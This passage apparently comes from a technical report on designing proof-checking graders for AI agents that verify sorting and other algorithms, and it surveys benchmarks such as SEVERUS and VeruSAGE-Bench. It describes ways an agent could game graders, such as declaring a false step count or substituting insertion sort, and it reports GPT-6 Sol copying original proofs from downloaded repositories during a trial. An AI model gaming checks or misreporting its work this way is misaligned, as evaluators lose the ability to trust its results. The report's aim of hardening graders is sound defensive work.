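The behaviour also changes between versions. Figueroa-Reid (2025), in *opaque recursion definitions break mergeSort decidability*, reported that Lean 4.19 could no longer confirm by computation that merge sort leaves the list `[1]` unchanged. The definition of `mergeSort` had apparently stayed the same, but the rules for unfolding had changed. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explained in the same discussion that to evaluate a function defined by well-founded recursion, Lean has to simplify the proof that the recursion ends, which can take exponential time. He advised against well-founded recursion for any function that people want to unfold this way. Lean's release notes for a 2026 version describe further changes to how far it unfolds definitions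 when checking equality.

The usual workaround is to give the function an extra number, called fuel, that falls by one with each call:

```lean
def mergeSortFuel : Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | 0, xs => xs
  | k + 1, xs =>
    if xs.length < 2 then xs else
      merge (mergeSortFuel k (xs.take (xs.length / 2)))
            (mergeSortFuel k (xs.drop (xs.length / 2)))
```

The recursion is now structural, since `k` is a direct part of `k + 1`, and the equation for `k + 1` holds by `rfl`. But the agent also has to prove that the program never runs out of fuel before the list is sorted. For merge sort this is easy, because the length of the list is always enough fuel.

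To pass the `rfl` test, a program must merge the two halves at every level, which rules out single-element merges as well as unrelated sorts. The test doesn't check the code inside `merge`, and its result depends on small choices in the program's text, such as how it computes the halves. A task author who specifies the equation this closely might as well supply the main program.

### Counting comparisons

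A second approach is to have the program count its own steps. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library for computer science with a type called `TimeM`, whose values pair a result with a number of steps. When a program runs one computation after another, their step counts add up, and a command called `tick` adds one. The paper's merge sort places a `tick` at each comparison between two elements.

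The theorem about the result is the same as before. A second theorem states that sorting *n* elements takes at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. One proof is by induction. Each half has at most ⌈*n*/2⌉ elements, and ⌈log₂ ⌈*n*/2⌉⌉ = ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 1. By the induction hypothesis, sorting the two halves takes at most *n*(⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 1) comparisons in total. Merging takes at most *n* more, which gives the bound of *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉.

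For eight elements, the bound is 24 comparisons. Insertion sort needs 28 on a list in descending order, so the theorem is false for insertion sort and no agent can prove it. Merging one element at a time fails for the same reason.

However, the bound doesn't exclude binary insertion sort, which uses binary search to find where each new element belongs. Its worst case is 17 comparisons for eight elements and 9,217 for 1,024, the same as merge sort's. It still takes quadratic time because it has to move elements aside or walk along a list to reach the right place, but a count of comparisons doesn't include this work.

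Heapsort is another substitute. It arranges the elements in a tree with the largest at the top, then repeatedly removes the top element and repairs the tree. The usual version can need roughly twice as many comparisons as merge sort, so it would fail the exact bound. It passes if the author asks only for order *n* log *n* comparisons, or allows a larger constant to accept a merge sort that compares some pairs twice.

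Tightening the bound on comparisons won't rule out binary insertion sort as a substitute for merge sort, because it would pass any limit that merge sort does. There is also little room to tighten the bound. *Verified Textbook Algorithms*, a survey by Nipkow, Eberl and Haslbeck, reports that Eberl has proved in Isabelle that no comparison sort can do better than order *n* log *n*. For 1,024 elements, every such sort needs at least 8,770 comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort needs 9,217.

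Nor does `TimeM` stop an agent from reporting a false count:

```lean
def mergeSort (xs : List Nat) : TimeM (List Nat) :=
  ⟨insertionSort xs, 0⟩
```

This program runs an ordinary insertion sort with a declared step count of zero. Barrett and colleagues note that the ticks are manual and that a user could get them wrong by accident, and an agent could also do so on purpose. Because the ticks are manual, the system also can't directly prove that every algorithm for a problem needs some minimum number of steps. Barrett and colleagues plan to add explicit models of computation later.

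Nipkow and colleagues describe the same weakness in an older method, where the person writing a proof also writes a separate function to count the program's operations. Nothing formal connects the two, so a person has to check that the function counts the right things. The alternative is to define a programming language inside the prover and specify how much time each operation takes. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* does this with time credits. A program's precondition includes a number of credits, and running the program uses them up. Its merge sort gets 2 credits for a list of at most one element. For longer lists, it gets 2 plus the credits for copying the halves, sorting them and merging the results.

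With a complete cost model, an agent can't hide a comparison. Binary insertion sort on an array then fails because moving elements also uses credits, but heapsort still passes. The agent has to write its program in the prover's special language, prove that the credits are enough and work out how the budget grows. Nipkow and colleagues mention a theorem, formalised by Eberl, that handles this last step for many divide-and-conquer programs, including merge sort.

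Some algorithms differ more clearly in span, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other, than in work, the total number of steps. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) verifies a parallel merge and bounds both. The merge takes the middle element of one list, finds its place in the other by binary search, and merges the parts on either side in parallel. For two lists of 1,024 elements, the limits are 22,528 for work and 484 for span, plus an allowance for small pieces. An ordinary merge can meet a linear limit on work, but it can need 2,047 comparisons one after another, so a suitable limit on span excludes it.

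Quicksort needs a different kind of bound, because its worst case is as bad as selection sort's. An author could require a good average running time over random pivots, but the agent would then have to reason formally about probability. According to Nipkow and colleagues, Van der Weegen and McKinna did this for quicksort in Coq by representing the program's random choices as a tree. Even an exact average wouldn't show which algorithm is running. Nipkow and colleagues point out that two algorithms with completely different structures can have the same distribution of running times, and that a prover can establish this.

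### Passing in the merge step

The third approach is to take away every way of comparing elements except the required helper. The author can do this by making the helper an argument of the program:

```lean
def sortWith {α R : Type} (empty : R) (single : α → R)
    (merge : R → R → R) (xs : List α) : R := sorry

def mergeSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  sortWith [] (fun x => [x]) merge xs
```

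The agent writes `sortWith` for unknown types of element, `α`, and sorted piece, `R`. The function can't compare two elements or look inside a piece. It can only make pieces from single elements and merge them, so the agent can't write a separate insertion sort and leave `merge` unused. The author writes `mergeSort`, which supplies the real merge, and the grader keeps that definition fixed.

*A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) characterises merge sort in much the same way, through an abstract function that becomes merge sort when given `merge`. Its proofs follow the binary tree of merges that the function performs, and different versions of merge sort can share much of the correctness proof. The abstraction may therefore add little work for an honest agent.

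On its own, this still allows the program to merge one element at a time. But the author can now pass in something other than a real merge:

```lean
theorem depth_bound {α : Type} (xs : List α) :
    sortWith 0 (fun _ => 0) (fun a b => max a b + 1) xs
      ≤ Nat.clog 2 xs.length := sorry
```

In this theorem, the pieces are numbers. A single element counts as 0, and merging two pieces gives one more than the larger number, so the result is the depth of the tree of merges. `Nat.clog 2` is the base-2 logarithm rounded up, which makes the limit 10 for 1,024 elements. A merge sort that halves the list has depth 10, so it passes. Merging one element at a time has depth 1,023, and sorting each half this way before a final merge has depth 512, so both fail.

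The equality argument doesn't apply here because `merge` has become an input. The two versions of `sortWith` agree when given a real merge of numbers but differ when given the function that measures depth. The agent has to do one extra induction, similar to the proof of the comparison bound but without ticks.

The lemma leaves two gaps. The agent could still write a `merge` that joins its inputs and sorts them from scratch, so `merge` needs its own limit on comparisons. Lean's standard axioms also allow a definition to test whether the unknown type `α` is `Nat` and, if so, use an ordinary insertion sort. Lean can't compile such a test, so the grader should reject any program that doesn't compile to executable code.

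The same approach is much weaker for quicksort. If an agent receives only a partition routine, it can partition the one-element list `[x]` around `p` and learn from the side `x` lands on whether `x` is at most `p`. That comparison is all it needs to write an insertion sort. Hiding the contents of the two sides wouldn't help, because a quicksort has to check whether a side is empty to know when to stop, and the same check reveals where `x` landed.

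## Which correct solutions does a required decomposition reject?

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a correct program that implements the requested algorithm but divides it into different parts. Quicksort and merge sort both have common versions that a seemingly reasonable requirement would exclude.

### Two ways to partition an array

Programmers usually run quicksort on an array. The partition routine rearranges a range of the array in place and returns a position, and quicksort then sorts the parts on either side. Many textbooks use Nico Lomuto's scheme, which takes the last element as the pivot, moves the elements no larger than it to the front, and finally swaps the pivot in behind them. An author with this scheme in mind might require the following contract, plus lines stating that the range keeps the same elements and the rest of the array doesn't change:

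```dafny
method Partition(a: array<int>, lo: int, hi: int) returns (p: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < hi < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures lo <= p <= hi
  ensures forall i :: lo <= i < p ==> a[i] <= a[p]
  ensures forall i :: p < i <= hi ==> a[p] <= a[i]
```

The last two lines mean that the element at `p` is in its final place. Tony Hoare, who invented quicksort, partitioned differently. Two indices move inwards from the ends of the range, skipping elements already on the correct side. When both stop, the routine swaps the elements at those indices. It returns the point where the indices meet. In the usual textbook form, everything up to that point is no larger than anything after it, but the pivot need not be at the boundary.

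Given the array `[3, 5, 1, 2, 4]`, Lomuto's scheme uses 4 as the pivot, produces `[3, 1, 2, 4, 5]` and returns 3, the position of the 4. Hoare's scheme with 3 as the pivot produces `[2, 1, 5, 3, 4]` and returns 1. Quicksort can finish correctly from either result. But with `p` equal to 1, the contract requires `a[0] <= a[1]`, and 2 is larger than 1, so an agent cannot prove the contract for Hoare's scheme.

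The excluded scheme is arguably better than Lomuto's. It makes about a third as many swaps on average, and it splits a range of equal elements evenly, whereas Lomuto's scheme makes quicksort quadratic on such a range. An agent could add a final swap that moves the pivot to the boundary, much as Hoare's original description did, but would then have more to prove.

A contract based on Hoare's scheme would exclude Lomuto's in turn. Quicksort would call itself on the ranges `lo..p` and `p+1..hi`, so the contract has to guarantee that `p < hi`. Otherwise the first call could receive the whole range again and never finish. Lomuto's routine violates this guarantee because it returns `hi` whenever the last element is the largest.

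The author can admit both by asking for two positions, which divide the range into a left part, a finished middle and a right part:

```dafny
method Partition(a: array<int>, lo: int, hi: int) returns (l: int, r: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < hi < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures lo <= l <= r <= hi + 1 && l <= hi && lo < r
  ensures forall i, j :: lo <= i < j <= hi && l <= j && i < r ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures forall i, j :: l <= i < j < r ==> a[i] == a[j]
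```

In Lomuto's scheme the middle is the pivot, and in Hoare's it is empty. A three-way partition also fits, with all copies of the pivot in the middle. A quicksort with two pivots still fails, because it leaves three parts to sort. The final line prevents `Partition` from sorting the whole range itself and returning all of it as the middle, leaving nothing for quicksort to sort.

### Merge sorts with no split

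Bottom-up merge sort treats every element as a sorted run of length one, merges neighbouring runs in pairs, and repeats this until one run is left, so it never splits the input. Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann described it in 1948. If a task requires a `split` function, the agent can write and verify one, but a bottom-up program doesn't need to call it. If the agent leaves it uncalled, a check for unused helpers would reject the submission.

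The program can also violate a condition on the sizes of the pieces. Given `[4, 1, 3, 2, 5]`, the first pass produces the runs `1 4`, `2 3` and `5`, and the second produces `1 2 3 4` and `5`. The last merge therefore joins a four-element list to a one-element list. To stop single-element merges, an author might add a `Merge` contract that requires lists of nearly equal length, and this contract would forbid the last merge.

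Haskell's standard library has a sort that exploits any order already in the input. Dross, Furia and colleagues set it as a problem in a verification competition, which they describe in *VerifyThis 2019* (2020). The algorithm cuts the input into segments that steadily rise or fall, reverses the falling ones, and merges the results in pairs. Given `3 2 8 9 3 4 5`, it finds the segments `3 2`, `8 9` and `3 4 5`, reverses the first, and needs two rounds of merging.

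The equation `sort_split` would cause little trouble for either program, since it holds for every correct sort. Requirements that depend on how a program works reject more solutions. Both programs would fail the test that the equation holds by `rfl`. The requirement that best excludes insertion sort is to pass `merge` in as an argument and bound the depth of the merges. The bottom-up version would meet it, since its depth for five elements is exactly the permitted 3. But this requirement would exclude the merge sort that Haskell programmers actually use, which has to compare elements to find its segments and can't do that if it receives only `merge`.

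### Lemmas about lists and programs about arrays

The lemma `JoinSorted`, about joining two sorted sequences, suits a quicksort that returns new lists. An in-place quicksort doesn't join anything, because the two sorted parts are already next to each other in the array. Its proof must instead show, for example, that the second recursive call doesn't change the first part.

An agent can still apply `JoinSorted` to slices of the array, since Dafny treats a slice as a sequence. However, the solver may prove the final order directly from the contracts of the recursive calls. The agent would then have proved the lemma without using it, and the grader could reject a correct quicksort for that reason. A required function of type `List Nat → List Nat → List Nat` is harder to work around. A merge that writes into an array buffer has a different type, so the agent would have to write a list version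 just to satisfy the grader.

In all these cases the agent can read the requirements before it starts, and will usually write a solution that fits them. False rejection then mostly means that the agent does extra work, or fails when it could have verified a solution with its own decomposition.

### How people divide the same problem

Verification competitions give some idea of how much correct solutions vary. In the VerifyThis series, which began in 2011, teams get about an hour to verify a short but intricate program in any tool they like. *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011*, by Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues, describes a problem where the program was fixed. The program finds the largest element of an array `a` using two positions, `x` and `y`, which start at opposite ends. At each step it compares the elements at these positions and discards the smaller by moving its position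 inwards, until the positions meet at a maximum.

Four teams proved this program correct, with differently worded loop invariants:

| Team's tool | Main invariant |
|---|---|
| KeY | Every discarded element is at most `a[x]` or at most `a[y]` |
| Why3 | Every discarded element is at most the larger of `a[x]` and `a[y]` |
| Dafny (revised) | Any element larger than both `a[x]` and `a[y]` lies between them |
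| KIV | The maximum of the whole array lies somewhere from `x` to `y` |

The organisers were surprised by how much the invariants varied. The KeY, Why3 and Dafny solutions state the same invariant in different ways, but KIV's is weaker. Take the array `[3, 1, 9, 1]`, with `x` at the second element and `y` at the last. This state satisfies KIV's invariant because the maximum is still in range, but it violates the other three because the discarded 3 is larger than both 1s. The program never reaches this state, and the proof doesn't need to exclude it. If the task had required the Why3 wording as a lemma, the KIV team would have had to prove something its proof didn't need.

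The teams' solutions varied more when they also wrote the program. Another problem asked for two values that each occur twice in an array. The KeY team wrote a function that counts occurrences and applied it to each possible value. The Dafny team removed the first duplicate pair from a sequence and looked for another. The Why3 team wrote one search that could ignore a given value and called it twice, while the KIV team wrote two nearly identical searches. A required `count` function would have suited the KeY team's program but been useless in the others.

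Some of this variety comes from the tools, so there should be less of it in a single-language benchmark. But teams using the same tool also made different choices. In the problem based on Haskell's sort, one Isabelle team represented the segments as a list of lists, and the other stored the positions of the cuts. Dross and colleagues report that storing positions suited Isabelle poorly, although their problem description used that representation. The team with lists of lists proved almost everything. In Huisman, Klebanov and colleagues' *VerifyThis 2015* (2016), one Dafny team gave the solver an explicit hint about a quantified statement, while another replaced that statement with a recursive definition.

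Human judges can allow for this. Dross and colleagues interviewed every team for 20 to 30 minutes and tried to keep an open mind about unexpected approaches, though they admit their expectations may have biased them. An automatic grader can make only the comparison its author programmed. Software for marking students' code has the same problem. *PyBryt* (2021) compares the intermediate values a student's program computes with those of a reference program. It accepts several references, because a single one would penalise students who chose another algorithm.

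### Taking the original lemmas away

The most detailed evidence on how agents divide proofs comes from *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild parts of proofs removed from six verified Rust projects. Earlier Verus benchmarks, such as VeruSAGE-Bench, mostly supply the supporting lemmas.

Their running example is a function `is_sorted`, which checks that a list of integers is in ascending order and contains no value more than twice. Its proof depends on 17 lemmas. One is that three equal neighbours imply at least three occurrences of that value. Another is that, in a sorted list without three equal neighbours, each value occurs at most twice. Both rely on a more basic lemma about counting elements when two lists are joined.

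Each lemma can be in one of three states:

- A proved lemma keeps its statement and proof, and the agent can use it freely.
- An admitted lemma keeps its statement but loses its proof, which the agent has to supply.
- A hidden lemma disappears entirely, so the agent has to find its own way to do without it.

In an algorithm task, a required lemma corresponds to an admitted lemma, and a lemma the author leaves to the agent corresponds to a hidden lemma.

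Silva and colleagues call the tasks for one target theorem or function a quest, and divide each quest into levels. Their software generates the hardest level first, by removing the target's proof and hiding all its lemmas. It then works through the dependency graph, first restoring the statements of lemmas and then their proofs. The levels are numbered in the reverse of this order, so only one proof is missing at Level 1. The quest for `is_sorted` has 24 levels. At Level 22, the two lemmas about equal neighbours are admitted and the counting lemma is hidden. At Level 23, the agent also has to verify the function, and at Level 24 it gets no lemmas.

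The six projects produced 819 quests and 10,095 levels. Most quests are short, but one has 894 levels. That quest concerns Anvil, a project that verifies software for managing computer clusters.

A separate checker compares each submission with the original project. The executable code must match byte for byte, and every precondition and postcondition must be unchanged. The checker also searches the target and everything it depends on for `assume`, `admit` and similar ways of skipping a proof. Agents can add as many lemmas as they like. In an early trial, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original repositories in 11 attempts and copied the proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded that trial and cut off internet access for later runs of the GPT-6 models.

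### Success with less help

Silva and colleagues first tested three models on the longest quest of each project, with a limit of $5 and four hours per attempt. All three models succeeded less often and cost more as the researchers withdrew more of the proof. GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna solved every level on the three smaller projects. On a project about operating-system page tables, whose longest quest has 214 levels, they got no further than Levels 64 and 57. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't reach the last level of any of the six quests.

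They then ran the two GPT-6 models on a sample of 60 quests, ten from each project. Trying every level would have cost too much, so they used a binary search. The agent made up to three attempts at a level, and the majority result determined whether the next level was harder or easier. The search estimates the highest level that the agent solves more often than not. Adding up these levels over all quests and dividing by the total number of levels gives the share that the agent solves reliably.

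GPT-6 Sol solved the last level of 52 of the 60 quests but reliably solved only 35% of the levels. The two figures differ because the failures were all in long quests. On Anvil, for example, Sol solved nine of ten quests to the end, but the tenth contained 894 of the 981 levels in the project's sample. Luna also solved 35% of the levels, at about a fifth of the cost. These results partly reflect the budget, since 88 of Sol's 107 failed attempts ended when the $5 ran out.

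### Comparing the agents' proofs with the originals

An agent that succeeds at a level with hidden lemmas has worked out for itself how to divide the proof. Silva and colleagues compared Sol's successful proofs with the originals on 200 such tasks. In 32% of the tasks Sol added no new lemmas, in 53% it added only lemmas that differed from the hidden ones, and in 15% it restated at least one hidden lemma.

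To decide whether two lemmas match, their software removes each lemma's name, standardizes its parameter names and compares the statements, ignoring the proofs. Recall is the fraction of the hidden statements that the agent restated. Overlap (Jaccard similarity) is the number of shared statements divided by the number of different statements that appear in either proof. If the original had lemmas A, B, C and D, and the agent wrote A, E and F, recall is 1/4 because the agent restated one of the four original lemmas. Overlap is 1/6 because one of the six different statements is shared. Extra lemmas lower overlap but don't change recall.

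| Project | Tasks | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vest | 23 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Anvil | 19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| IronKV | 13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| TLA-RS | 56 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NRKernel | 34 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PMemLog | 55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 200 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Vest, a library for parsing data formats, is the clear exception. Its quests are the shortest among the six projects, with at most 11 levels, so there may be fewer sensible ways to divide its proofs. Without Vest, the average recall falls to about 0.03.

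A further measure compares how the lemmas depend on each other. Each lemma starts with a "colour" that represents its statement. The software then repeatedly gives it a new colour based on its current one and those of the lemmas it calls. Two lemmas finish with the same colour only if they state the same thing and call lemmas that also match. The score is the number of shared colours divided by the number in either proof, counting repeats. In the example above, if the original proves A from B but the agent proves A from E, the two versions of A get different colours and no longer count as shared. Both this score and the overlap in statements fell sharply as more lemmas were hidden.

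All of these measures depend on wording, so they count two logically equivalent lemmas as different if they are written in different forms. They may therefore understate how similar the proofs are mathematically. For a required decomposition, however, wording is the relevant comparison, since Comparator and SafeVerify also compare the form of a statement.

A proof with no new lemmas doesn't necessarily have fewer steps. The agents wrote more of their reasoning as assertions inside proofs, which made up 30% of their proof lines compared with 24% in the originals. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compares a human and an agent proof of the same fixed contracts in another project. There, the agent divided the work more finely, using more helper proofs but less proof code overall. Its version of a shared lemma typically took 12 lines, compared with 17 for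 the human version.

### What the figures imply for algorithm tasks

The figures show that a correct proof of a fixed program can take many forms, and that an agent working freely rarely arrives at the original author's lemmas. They do not show that a grader with required lemmas would reject 85% of correct solutions, because nobody asked the agents to restate the hidden lemmas, and they might have proved many of them if given the statements. The sample also includes only successful attempts by one model.

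The rate of false rejection could be higher in algorithm tasks, because the agent also writes the program and its lemmas tend to follow the code. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), the agent proved 56 statements about a program, using separate inductions for the program's insertion step, its fold and a step that combines neighbouring items. A program without those steps would need other lemmas. The rate could also be lower, because some helper contracts have an obvious form. Most programmers asked to specify `merge` would write that it returns a sorted list with the same elements, whereas a lemma deep inside a page-table proof has no such standard statement. Measuring the rate directly would require checking many independently written, correct versions of the same algorithm against one required decomposition.

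### When a fixed lemma is harder than a hidden one

Removing help usually makes a task harder, but Silva and colleagues point out that it may sometimes make one easier. At Level 22 of `is_sorted`, the function's original proof is still in place and cites the two lemmas about equal neighbours, so the agent has to prove both exactly as stated. At Level 24, the last level, the function's proof is also removed, and the agent can use any lemma that works. Level 24 could therefore be easier than Level 22 if one of the original lemmas is difficult and a simpler one would suffice.

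They offer this as a reason why difficulty might not rise steadily, but did not test it separately. Their results on a verified version of Raft, a protocol by which several servers agree on a shared log, show how much a few fixed statements can matter. Every level from 112 to 223 of its longest quest includes the same three inductive lemmas. Each time Luna failed in this range, it failed on exactly those three and proved the lemmas added at higher levels.

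An author can create this difficulty by accident. Suppose the task is to sort lists of integers, but the reference solution sorts arbitrary records, and its merge lemma covers any ordering and also states that equal records keep their original order. No caller can tell equal integers apart, so a plain `merge_sorted` and `merge_perm` would be enough. An agent that could easily have verified the sort may fail to prove the stronger lemma that the task requires.

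Freedom to choose the decomposition also helps in mathematics. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of a proof that needs a number at least as large as both A and B. The original proof uses the larger of the two. For non-negative A and B, the agent uses A + B + 1 instead, because Lean's arithmetic tactics can then finish the proof without considering cases. A required lemma about the maximum would have blocked this substitution.

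### False statements

A required statement can also be wrong. Consider this version of the merge lemma, where the author has forgotten to assume that the two inputs are sorted:

```lean
theorem merge_sorted (xs ys : List Nat) : Sorted (merge xs ys) := sorry
```

If a required lemma mistakenly says that `merge` returns a sorted list for any inputs, rather than only for sorted ones, it rejects correct solutions that use an ordinary merge. For example, merging `[2, 1]` with `[3]` gives `[2, 1, 3]`, which isn't sorted. The lemma does hold for a `merge` that joins the lists and sorts the result from scratch, so the task accepts exactly the sort of helper that the requirement was supposed to prevent.

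Other mistakes in a contract rule out every solution. For example, a partition contract might require `lo` to contain only elements strictly smaller than the pivot, `hi` to contain only strictly larger ones, and the two parts together to contain every element. No routine can satisfy this contract when the list contains another copy of the pivot. An author who tried only lists of distinct numbers would not notice the problem.

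Experts make such errors too. In the problem based on Haskell's sort, a couple of teams assumed that rising and falling segments must alternate. The sequence `6 3 4 2 5 3 7` is a counterexample, since it divides into `6 3`, `4 2`, `5 3` and `7`, all of which count as falling. One team changed the algorithm to make the segments alternate, which complicated its proof. Reference programs can also contain errors, and in the rules that Huisman and colleagues printed, the organisers warn that they don't guarantee theirs. One of the 2015 problems is to decide whether a pattern is a prefix of a list after removing at most one element from the pattern. For the pattern `{1, 2}` and the list `{1}`, the correct answer is yes, but the supplied Java program reads past the end of the list.

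An agent can't easily tell a false lemma from a hard one, because the verifier reports a failure or a timeout in both cases. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, had Claude models verify 37 published algorithms. They examined seven failures that remained after they had tried every technique for helping the solver, and found that the statement was false in all seven.

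An agent that writes its own lemmas can correct them. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses each failed attempt at a lemma. A coordinating agent may then restate the lemma, drop it, or abandon the plan that led to it. The system produced accepted solutions for 76 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks. Under a required decomposition, an agent can't make any of these repairs to the task author's lemmas, so it can only keep trying or give up.

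### Mistaken claims that a lemma is impossible

A grader could let agents report faulty requirements, but it should not accept these reports without checking them. Among the failed attempts that Silva and colleagues studied, Luna stopped 17 times and Sol three times after concluding that the task was impossible as stated, typically because a lemma seemed to need a stronger precondition. These conclusions were wrong, since the original projects contain proofs of all these lemmas. Luna succeeded on another attempt at the same level in six of its 17 cases, and Sol did so in all three.

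A machine-checked refutation is much better evidence. To report that a statement is false, a prover in Maestro has to supply a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. The system can also return a formal proof that the target is false instead of a proof that it is true.

It is harder to prove that a required lemma is at fault when it describes a function that the agent writes. A counterexample to `merge_sorted` might only show that the agent's own `merge` has a bug, so the agent has to show that no function could satisfy the requirement. It can do this for the strict partition contract, because when the list contains only a copy of the pivot, neither part can contain that element. It can't do this for the faulty `merge_sorted`, because a function that sorts from scratch satisfies the statement. A person would have to notice that the lemma allows only incorrect programs.

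### When the task names one program

Many of these rejections can be defended. If a task requires Lomuto's partition, Hoare's is not a correct solution, and the grader should reject it. "Quicksort" refers to a family of programs, but a task author may well want one particular member, for example to verify code that a company already runs or to compare agents on identical work.

Wesselink and colleagues choose the program in advance. An agent first turns a published algorithm into pseudocode and a contract, and a person reviews both. The pseudocode, the contract and every definition the contract uses are then locked. The collection has separate entries for the Ford–Fulkerson and Edmonds–Karp algorithms, although both compute a maximum flow, and an agent can't submit one in place of the other. Rejecting a different program is therefore not a false rejection here.

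However, this reply justifies keeping the program fixed and has little bearing on the lemmas. Wesselink and colleagues left those to the agent, which wrote most of the collection's 2,351 lemmas as it went along and revised them when they failed. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for proofs about distributed systems. Agents can't change the description of the system or the theorem to prove, but they can define any supporting lemmas and invariants they want. In the paper's case studies, the choice of lemmas and invariants strongly affected how much there was to prove.

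Requiring specific lemmas makes sense when the task is to reproduce a particular argument. For example, Turing Agent turns a written mathematical proof into a Lean proof, and a reviewing agent compares the two at the end. The reviewer allows steps to be grouped differently and cited lemmas to be used directly, but objects if the Lean proof uses a different argument. A tool that looks for required declarations can't distinguish a regrouped proof from a different argument, because both show up as a missing lemma.

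## How much of the solution do the required statements give away?

A required lemma gives the agent part of a proof that it would otherwise have to work out. This hardly matters when the lemma is obvious, but some lemmas contain the hardest idea in the proof. The effect also depends on the model and on whether the agent has to prove the lemma or may just cite it.

### What merge sort's lemmas reveal

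If a task description asks for merge sort in Lean, a stub for `merge` reveals nothing new about the algorithm. The statement of `merge_sorted` also reveals little. It requires the agent to handle merging separately from recursion in the proof, but most agents would probably do that anyway.

Proving `merge_sorted` takes more thought. The proof is by induction, and its main case merges `x :: xs` with `y :: ys`, where `x ≤ y`. The result is `x` followed by the merge of `xs` and `y :: ys`. By the induction hypothesis this remainder is sorted, but the agent must also show that `x` is no larger than anything in it. The hypothesis doesn't cover that, so the agent needs a further fact, such as this one:

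```lean
theorem merge_lower_bound (m : Nat) (xs ys : List Nat)
    (hx : ∀ x ∈ xs, m ≤ x) (hy : ∀ y ∈ ys, m ≤ y) :
    ∀ z ∈ merge xs ys, m ≤ z := sorry
```

An agent given this lemma learns where the induction would have got stuck and how to continue. It could also derive the same fact from `merge_perm`, because every element of the merged list must come from one of the inputs. So `merge_perm`, which looks like a separate half of the specification, also supplies a missing step in the proof that the merged list is sorted.

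A lemma about a loop can give away even more. A merge written as a loop keeps a position in each input and adds one element at a time to an output `r`. An agent might start with the invariant that `r` is sorted. This is true, but it isn't enough to prove that `r` stays sorted, because it doesn't rule out an output of `[5]` when the next element is 3. The author could write a stronger invariant into the task:

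```dafny
predicate MergeInv(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>, i: nat, j: nat, r: seq<int>) {
  i <= |a| && j <= |b| && Sorted(r) &&
  multiset(r) == multiset(a[..i]) + multiset(b[..j]) &&
  (forall x, y :: x in r && y in a[i..] ==> x <= y) &&
  (forall x, y :: x in r && y in b[j..] ==> x <= y)
}

lemma TakeLeft(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>, i: nat, j: nat, r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(a) && Sorted(b) && MergeInv(a, b, i, j, r)
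  requires i < |a| && (j == |b| || a[i] <= b[j])
  ensures MergeInv(a, b, i + 1, j, r + [a[i]])
```

The last two lines of `MergeInv` state that no element of `r` exceeds any element not yet merged from either input. The invariant is inductive, meaning that it is strong enough to prove that the next pass of the loop preserves it. `TakeLeft` gives the agent this invariant and the design of the loop, but the agent still has to write the code, a matching lemma for `b` and some hints for the solver.

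An agent that can trust the required statements also avoids wasting time trying to prove false ones. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Atmosphere, an operating system whose proofs were unfinished. One of its lemmas stated that removing the first element of a sequence leaves a sequence that doesn't contain that element, which is false for `[1, 1]`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made several attempts at a proof before it questioned the lemma and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. It found five faulty lemmas in the same file, and Atmosphere's developers confirmed all five.

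### Lemmas to cite and lemmas to prove

A lemma supplied with a proof can only save work, since the agent can cite it or ignore it. A required lemma reveals the same information, but the agent must also prove it. If a task requires `merge_lower_bound`, an agent that would have used `merge_perm` instead has one more theorem to prove. The helper goals in Tan's Dalek Bench are required lemmas.

Most experiments on removing lemmas start from tasks that supply the lemmas already proved. When researchers remove a lemma, the agent has to find a replacement and also prove it. An agent given a required lemma still has to prove it, so these experiments probably overstate how much a required lemma would help.

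### VeruSAGE-Bench without the lemmas

VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects. Each task is to prove one function or lemma correct in Verus. Yang and colleagues put everything that function or lemma depends on into a single file and removed the original proof. In 460 of the tasks, the human proof used helper lemmas. The normal version keeps the statements of these lemmas and lets the agent assume them. The no-lemma version removes them, except for axioms that no agent could prove.

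Yang and colleagues ran the no-lemma version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both in a general coding agent that could run Verus as often as it liked. Without the lemmas, Sonnet's success rate on the 460 tasks fell from 71% to 57%, while Opus's fell from 92% to 87%. The no-lemma results for each project were:

| Project | Tasks | Success (Sonnet / Opus) | Minutes per task (Sonnet / Opus) | Cost per task (Sonnet / Opus) |
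|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, logic library | 83 | 95% / 100% | 2.6 / 1.8 | $2.7 / $1.5 |
| Anvil, cluster controller | 58 | 19% / 41% | 10.7 / 45.9 | $11.5 / $96.3 |
| IronKV, key-value store | 30 | 50% / 97% | 11.7 / 10.1 | $13.2 / $21.5 |
| Memory allocator | 47 | 72% / 100% | 9.9 / 25.2 | $11.8 / $24.4 |
| Node replication | 5 | 100% / 100% | 5.7 / 3.2 | $6.3 / $7.3 |
| NRKernel, page tables | 133 | 44% / 84% | 14.2 / 46.4 | $14.1 / $85.2 |
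| Atmosphere, operating system | 71 | 58% / 96% | 15.5 / 45.6 | $12.2 / $59.2 |
| Persistent storage | 29 | 55% / 93% | 10.5 / 14.9 | $10.9 / $28.0 |
| Vest, parsers | 4 | 100% / 100% | 6.0 / 2.6 | $3.6 / $3.6 |
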